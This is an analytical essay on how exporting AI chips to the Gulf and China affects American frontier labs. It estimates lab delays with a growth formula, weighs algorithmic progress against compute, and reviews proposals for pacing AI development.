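Patel and colleagues argued in May 2025 that the agreements "do not weaken compute availability for the US" but strengthen it. They reasoned that American grids were reaching their limits, so American companies would soon have trouble finding places to run new chips. The Gulf could provide the power, and they expected most of the computing there to go to American companies. In the terms of the example, they expected both D and u to be large.

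They also thought Gulf money would pay for data centres that nobody else would finance. Large technology companies had cash but didn't want to build speculatively, while a small rise in interest rates could make a start-up cloud company fail. Gulf state funds can accept lower returns, and they would invest some of their money in the United States. The Saudi company DataVolt, for instance, planned to invest $20 billion in American data centres.

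Finally, they argued that the agreements would commit the Gulf to American technology before China had chips to sell there. The Middle East Institute also argued for building abroad, on the grounds that the United States needs overseas partners if it is to have more total compute than China.

The power argument was reasonable at the time. CFR, which was warier of the deals, agreed that slow permits and limited grid capacity severely constrained American data centres. A lab with chips in storage would have been better off running them in Abu Dhabi.

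The argument about money was weaker even then. ChinaTalk published a critique that month, with comments by its editor, Jordan Schneider, which pointed out that the big American technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars and could probably buy every advanced chip available. If so, Gulf money would compete for the same chips rather than increase the supply. TSMC later said that demand exceeded supply even after it had allowed for customers' finances, which supports this view.

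### Could the United States build the power itself?

In its critique, ChinaTalk accepted that electricity was the Gulf's most valuable offer. But it argued that the United States could generate the power at home, since it has the natural gas and its slow permitting is a policy choice. Schneider thought the deals would "cannibalize US build-out".

The effect on American labs, however, depends on what the United States would actually have built. A power plant that can't be built until Congress changes the law won't help a lab that needs compute next year. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by ChinaTalk, thought local opposition would prevent the United States from building fast enough. He said he would probably have made the deals if he were president, though with very little confidence.

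The Gulf can't provide unlimited power quickly either. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). Saudi Arabia seems to be building its grid connections first. In November 2026, Humain signed loan agreements worth up to $667 million (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). About $293 million of that is for GPUs that would use roughly 25 MW, while $373 million is for grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW, according to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) by Nexithon Technologies, a small publisher. Nexithon believes Saudi Arabia lacks power connections that arrive on time. If it is right, some chips sent there could wait for electricity too.

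### Control over chips abroad

An American lab can lose access to a foreign data centre even with a valid contract. ChinaTalk's critique noted that the host country can always cut the power. CEPA warned that if American companies came to depend on Gulf energy to train their models, Saudi Arabia and the UAE would gain long-term leverage over them. Both governments would lose money and American goodwill if they cut off access, but the threat alone could help them in a negotiation, perhaps over more chips for their own companies.

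War has been a more immediate danger. In March 2026, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and customers still had disrupted services in September, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Iran's armed forces later named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. Stan cites a Reuters report that the UAE now plans a network of smaller, better-protected sites instead of one huge campus. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the plan or how much it would cost.

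Spreading the campus across several sites weakens the case for Gulf compute. It could delay the campus, which would remove much of the benefit of having power ready early. It could also make the sites less suitable for training, because a very large training run works best when its chips are close together, while serving users from several small sites is much easier.

Critics also worry that China could gain access to the chips. CFR warned that smugglers could move them to China, while ChinaTalk published a critique arguing that Chinese companies were more likely to rent them remotely. Sacks said an auditor could simply visit and count the server racks, but that would not detect remote use. Patel and colleagues thought smuggling unlikely because American companies would run most of the machines, and they proposed strict checks on customers. These security concerns are serious, but they affect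 an American lab's supply only if they lead Washington to stop exports or force an operator to exclude customers.

### Local companies' claim on scarce chips

Senate Democrats argued that the deals would deprive American developers of "highly sought-after chips needed here", according to CEPA. That is hard to dispute during a shortage for the chips that Gulf companies use themselves. Of 500,000 chips a year, G42's 20% would be 100,000. American labs could still use those chips if G42 rented them out, and Patel and colleagues expected American cloud companies to use some of them.

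Patel and colleagues themselves wrote that Huawei couldn't make enough chips to sell outside China. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by defenders of the deals, that the Gulf would otherwise have bought Chinese chips. Schneider concluded that the Gulf's alternative was to have no chips at all, so Washington could have asked for much more, such as letting American cloud companies switch the machines off. He was probably right about 2025. Refusing the deals would have left more chips for other buyers, though the United States might have lost some influence in the region.

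G42's position has since strengthened. The July rule lets it import chips without a licence, just as Microsoft can, and BIS doesn't mention the 80/20 split in its explanation of the rule. The split may still apply under the agreement between the two governments. If it doesn't, G42 could try to buy a larger share, and Nvidia would decide whether to sell it more.

### Has the chip shortage weakened the power argument?

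Chip supply has overtaken power as the main constraint, at least for chips delivered in 2026 and 2027. SemiAnalysis thought so by March 2026. If American data centres have power waiting for chips, sending 100,000 chips to the Gulf leaves American labs with about 20,000 fewer, even if they use 80% of the chips sent there.

The power argument could still hold in particular places. A lab that wants a gigawatt on one site may find it sooner in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia, even if smaller American sites have power to spare. But keeping those chips in the US would still help other American labs. Power could also become a tighter limit than chips again once TSMC's new fabs open, and a Gulf data centre finished in 2028 might then be very useful. That would be a good reason to build the power supply now and send most of the chips later, much as Saudi Arabia seems to be doing.

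Better data could settle much of this disagreement. The most useful would be delivery records showing whether American buyers had powered space for the chips when Nvidia shipped them to the Gulf. If those buyers had been asking Nvidia to postpone deliveries, SemiAnalysis's argument would look much stronger. Cloud contracts would show what share of the Gulf chips' computing American labs use, and for how long. Neither record is public, although BIS could ask approved companies for both.

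The promised investment in the United States is also hard to judge. If the UAE pays for an American power plant that nobody else would have built, American labs can run more chips later. If it pays for a data centre that Amazon would have built anyway, or fills a new one with GPUs that another American company wanted, labs gain very little.

The effect on supply so far is probably small, because the US government authorised only 70,000 chips in November 2025 and the Abu Dhabi campus is only now being tested. The effect could grow quickly if the UAE starts importing 500,000 chips a year. At about 21 accelerators per wafer, that many chips would take around 24,000 of TSMC's wafers and have the computing power of more than 1.1 million H100s. Other users would get the equivalent of about 230,000 H100s a year if American labs used 80% of that computing power, or about 910,000 if American labs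 used 20%.

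## How much delay does losing chips cause a frontier lab?

Losing the equivalent of 910,000 H100s would delay a lab less as its total compute grows. OpenAI's entire compute was equivalent to about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A simple formula gives a first estimate of the delay.

### From lost chips to lost time

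Let C be a lab's compute today and g the factor by which it grows each year. After t years the lab has C × gᵗ. If it loses a share f of that, it has as much as it would otherwise have had D years earlier:

(1 − f) × C × gᵗ = C × gᵗ⁻ᴰ

Solving for D gives the delay in years:

D = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln g

If compute triples every year, losing 2% of it costs about 0.018 years, or 7 days. Losing 10% costs 35 days.

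| Share of compute lost | Compute doubles yearly | Triples | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11 days | 7 days | 5 days |
| 10% | 55 days | 35 days | 28 days |
| 25% | 151 days | 96 days | 76 days |

A fast-growing lab loses less time than a slow-growing one because it replaces the missing chips sooner. It may still be willing to pay more to avoid the wait, since labs grow fastest when they want chips most, but the formula measures only time.

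How long the delay lasts depends on whether the lab keeps losing chips. If a lab misses one batch worth 10% of its compute and then gets everything it planned, it starts out about 35 days behind. After a year in which its planned compute triples, the missing batch is only 3.3% of what the lab would have had, and the delay has shrunk to 11 days. If the lab instead gets 10% fewer chips than planned every year, it stays about 35 days behind.

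Slower growth is worse than a one-time loss of chips, because the delay gets longer every year. If compute grows by a factor of 2.7 a year instead of 3, then after three years the lab has 0.9³, or 73%, of the compute it would have had, which puts it about 3.5 months behind. To slow growth that much, exports would have to take 15% of the lab's new chips in the first year, 24% in the second and 31% in the third. One large order for China couldn't cause losses that rise like this, but a policy that let exports grow faster than production might.

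### How fast labs' compute is growing

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its computing capacity over time, measured in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so its capacity roughly tripled each year. Newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled each year.

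Spending on computing has grown at similar rates. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, because the price of a calculation also changes.

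Labs' computing capacity has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of it. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the total's growth at 2.6-fold over a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied American labs together probably used less than half.

Frontier labs' share of the chip supply can't rise forever. Once it levels off, a lab's compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows, and the same loss of chips will delay the lab longer. Losing 10% of its compute sets a lab back 28 days if its compute quadruples every year, but 40 days if it grows 2.6-fold. Threefold annual growth is a reasonable middle value for 2026.

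### What the H200s for China could have cost

The next input is the amount of AI compute in the United States. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s worldwide. About 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so the country had the equivalent of about 15 million. If the worldwide total grew 2.6-fold during 2026 and the US percentage stayed the same, the United States would have about 24 million by the middle of the year and 39 million by the end.

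Nvidia made at least 250,000 H200s for China early in 2026. The mid-2026 figure is the right one to use for them, because any Blackwells Nvidia could have made instead would have come into use around then. This section uses a million chips as a large hypothetical order because that is close to the most that outsiders thought the January rule would allow.

If memory is the bottleneck, each H200 displaces up to 0.75 B200s. At that rate, 250,000 H200s displace 187,500 B200s, which have the computing power of about 426,000 H100s, and a million H200s displace the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. If processor wafers are the bottleneck, the losses are a third smaller.

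The table gives the delay in three cases, assuming that compute triples every year.

| Case | 250,000 H200s | 1 million H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Low: wafers are the bottleneck, Americans would have had 75% of the lost chips, and all US users share the loss | 3 days | 12 days |
| Middle: the same, but memory is the bottleneck | 4 days | 18 days |
| High: memory is the bottleneck, and the five biggest US labs bear the whole loss | 14 days | 58 days |

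The high case uses Epoch AI's estimates for individual labs at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

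Together they had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. If that total was on track to triple over the year, they had 10.6 million by mid-2026, and losing 426,000 would have reduced it by 4%.

A fair range for the delay is therefore 3 to 14 days for the 250,000 chips and 12 to 58 days for a million. The delay could also be zero if the H200s came from old stock or from wafers that phone makers had given up. The delay from a one-off loss also shrinks over time, and the middle estimate for 250,000 chips falls from 4 days to 3 by the end of 2026.

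The delay depends most on who would have had the missing chips. Changing the growth factor from 4 to 2 only doubles the delay, and replacing the wafer figure with the memory figure increases it by half. But if xAI alone had gone without all 187,500 B200s, it would have lost about 40% of its compute and fallen five and a half months behind. A national average can therefore hide a serious problem for one lab, although nobody has suggested that this happened to xAI.

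Frontier labs may lose less than an equal share because they can outbid a bank or a university for rented GPUs, in which case the shortage costs them money instead of compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to labs' growth. But the labs want the newest chips, and making new H200s means making fewer of those.

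The same formula applies to the UAE's planned imports. If they reduce American labs' supply by the equivalent of 230,000 to 910,000 H100s, the delay is 2 to 8 days when the loss is spread over all American users at the end of 2026.

### What a lab cuts when it is short of compute

A lab that loses chips can cut some uses of compute more than others. Labs use compute for small experiments that test ideas, for each model's final training run, and for inference, which means answering users' requests. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024 a larger share went to R&D, mostly for experiments rather than final training runs.

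Suppose a lab with an even split loses 10% of its compute. The delay to its research depends on what it decides to protect.

| Lab's choice | Compute for R&D | Compute for users | Research delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut both equally | −10% | −10% | 35 days |
| Protect R&D | No change | −20% | None |
| Protect users | −20% | No change | 74 days |

A lab that fears falling behind would probably lean towards the second option, and one that needs revenue towards the third. Protecting R&D means turning customers away, raising prices or tightening usage limits. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion that year. So labs were already making this choice, and losing more chips would make it harder. Lost revenue could also mean fewer chips later, though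 probably not soon if investors cover the gap.

The final training run is easy to protect. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, some considerably fewer (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since McCandlish wrote only "most".

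By a rough calculation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use less than 1% of Anthropic's compute for a year. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Assuming the run achieves 40% of that, it would take 100,000 H100s about 29 days, or 2.9 million H100-days. Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for 434 million H100-days in a year.

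Even if the calculation is wrong by a factor of five, a lab that loses a tenth of its chips can still do its final training run on schedule. It might have trouble finding enough chips in one place, but most of the loss would come from the chips it uses for experiments and for serving users.

### Have labs ever blamed a lack of chips?

OpenAI has come closest to saying that a shortage of compute held up its models. In October 2024, chief executive Sam Altman told Reddit users that the company couldn't ship as many things in parallel as it wanted and faced hard decisions about allocating compute. In February 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", so it released GPT-4.5 first to its highest-paying subscribers. Other paying users waited about a week while OpenAI added tens of thousands of GPUs.

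In the GPT-4.5 case, the clearer of the two, the shortage delayed access to a model OpenAI had already trained. Neither statement mentioned exports. No frontier lab seems to have said publicly that a lack of chips delayed the training of a particular model.

That silence is fairly weak evidence. Labs generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even Anthropic's rough figure had a downside. A lab short of chips might also notice the many experiments it never ran more than any postponed model.

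### Does progress come from chips or from better algorithms?

The calculations so far treat a lab's progress as depending on compute alone. But labs also find better algorithms, meaning training methods and model designs that get more capability out of the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts scores from many tests on a single scale to compare old and new models. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a lab needs only about a sixth as much compute to reach the same level a year later.

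If algorithms improve by a factor a each year whatever happens to the chips, the two kinds of growth multiply, and the delay becomes

D = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / (ln g + ln a)

With g = 3 and a = 6, losing 10% of compute delays the lab by 13 days instead of 35, and losing 2% delays it by less than 3 days. Algorithms account for about 62% of the growth in this example, which is consistent with the guess in *My picture of the present in AI* that they make up perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress.

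Data from Anthropic also suggest that algorithms are important to progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published figures on its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

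OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, but it scored 137 on the index and o3 scored 149. The tests used different settings, so small gaps mean little. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, so these results are stronger evidence that labs shouldn't rely on pretraining alone than that they don't need chips.

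In October 2026, Google DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend on Google's internal capability index. The company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. It also reported that using AI to write code had not significantly sped up its overall progress.

The two companies may be describing their own situations. Google has an enormous fleet of TPUs and can improve a model by using more of them. Anthropic has had less compute than OpenAI, and McCandlish thinks its training is more efficient than its competitors'. A lab in Anthropic's position would look harder for ways to save compute. McCandlish said that compute was still an important foundation for AI research and development, according to 凤凰网.

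### Finding better algorithms takes compute

Researchers test an idea by training models with and without it and comparing the results. With fewer chips, they can test fewer ideas, or test them only on small models. The estimate of 13 days is too low if losing chips also slows this research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress in algorithms is proportional to

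(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If a lab loses 10% of its R&D compute but keeps all its researchers, algorithmic progress slows to 0.9^0.45, or 95.4%, of its normal speed. With a sixfold yearly gain, that adds about 10 days of delay for each year the shortage lasts. The total is 24 days after one year and 34 after two, close to the 35 days from the first formula. The extra delay would probably level off, because a lab that is behind still has some of the easier discoveries left to make.

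AI agents now do part of the research, and they run on the same chips as the experiments. If agents did all of it, a lab with 10% less compute would have 10% less labour as well as 10% fewer experiments. Progress in algorithms would slow by the full 10%, and the total delay would reach 36 days after one year. As AI does more of the research, a lab is therefore less able to make up for missing chips with clever ideas.

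Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese lab DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated how many operations its developers used and how powerful their hardware was. About half would have been possible even under a very strict limit, such as 8 H100s. Barnett concluded that compute limits alone were unlikely to slow such discoveries dramatically.

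However, among the innovations that needed substantial resources, the amount needed roughly doubled each year. The list also covers only pretraining ideas that two companies published. Researchers may have tested and dropped many others, which the estimates could easily miss.

Some ideas are also useful only at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a model design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. A lab with only enough chips for small tests might measure the 1.1-fold gain and drop the idea. Davidson thinks this effect is modest over a few months, because labs measure their progress often and at close to their current scale. It could matter more over several years of restricted compute.

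### The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration

The best recent evidence comes from the evaluation group METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal performance data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

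Tadepalli objects that training compute is only part of the compute a research team uses. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them many more chips to test those ideas. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's own share of the acceleration below 50% and attributes much of the rest to R&D compute.

Both could be right about what they measured, since a lab can hold the size of its final runs steady while its experiments grow. But Tadepalli's argument depends on Anthropic having acted on the incentive, which outsiders can't easily check. METR's estimate of the acceleration is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR also disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had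 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If Tadepalli is right, a lab that loses chips for experiments to exports loses a large part of what has been speeding it up. Data on how labs divide their compute would help settle the question. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic began publishing such measurements in September 2026, partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

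### Why a six-week training delay might cost only days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

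The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is delayed. Its chips are still running experiments, and its researchers can keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning. When pretraining starts, it will use whatever they discovered during the wait. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same effect for a cap on pretraining. Unused discoveries accumulate, and once the cap is lifted, the lab can quickly return close to its earlier path.

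Rules that slow the research itself have a much larger effect in the same model. Amodei also proposed that labs wait before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied to every new model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays grow because each new model arrives late and then has less time to help build its successor.

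Losing chips falls somewhere between these cases. A lab could handle a small loss by starting a training run later, and the AI Futures estimate suggests that this would slow progress very little. But during Anthropic's delay, every chip stays available for other work. A lab that never receives its chips can't use them for experiments either, so the estimate that a six-week delay sets progress back 2 to 3 days doesn't apply directly to exports.

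The forecasters seem to think compute for research matters more than the date of any one training run. Lifland prefers caps on R&D compute to rules that block particular models. One such proposal, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), gives an example in which a lab cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%. By the first formula, that cut would set the lab's research back about 13 months, far longer than any estimate of the delay from H200 exports.

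### One lab's delay and the whole field's

A delay to one lab can also be much longer than the delay to AI progress as a whole. Suppose the leading lab is about to reach a new capability and the second lab is x days behind. If only the leader loses chips and falls back by D days, the capability arrives later by the smaller of D and x. If D is 35 and x is 10, the capability arrives 10 days later, and the second lab reaches it first. If only the third-place lab loses chips, the date may not change at all.

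Rentals between American labs, such as xAI's to Anthropic, hardly change the total number of chips those labs can use, but when a chip is exported to China, no American lab gets to use it. If the loss is spread across American labs in proportion to their size, each falls behind by about the same number of days and their ranking stays the same. The American field as a whole is then delayed nearly as long as each lab.

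So the same export could hurt one company badly but hardly change when a capability first appears, or it could delay every lab, and so the whole American field, by a few days. An investor in xAI would worry more about the first outcome, but the second is worse for a government concerned with the country's overall pace, even though no single lab would be hurt much.
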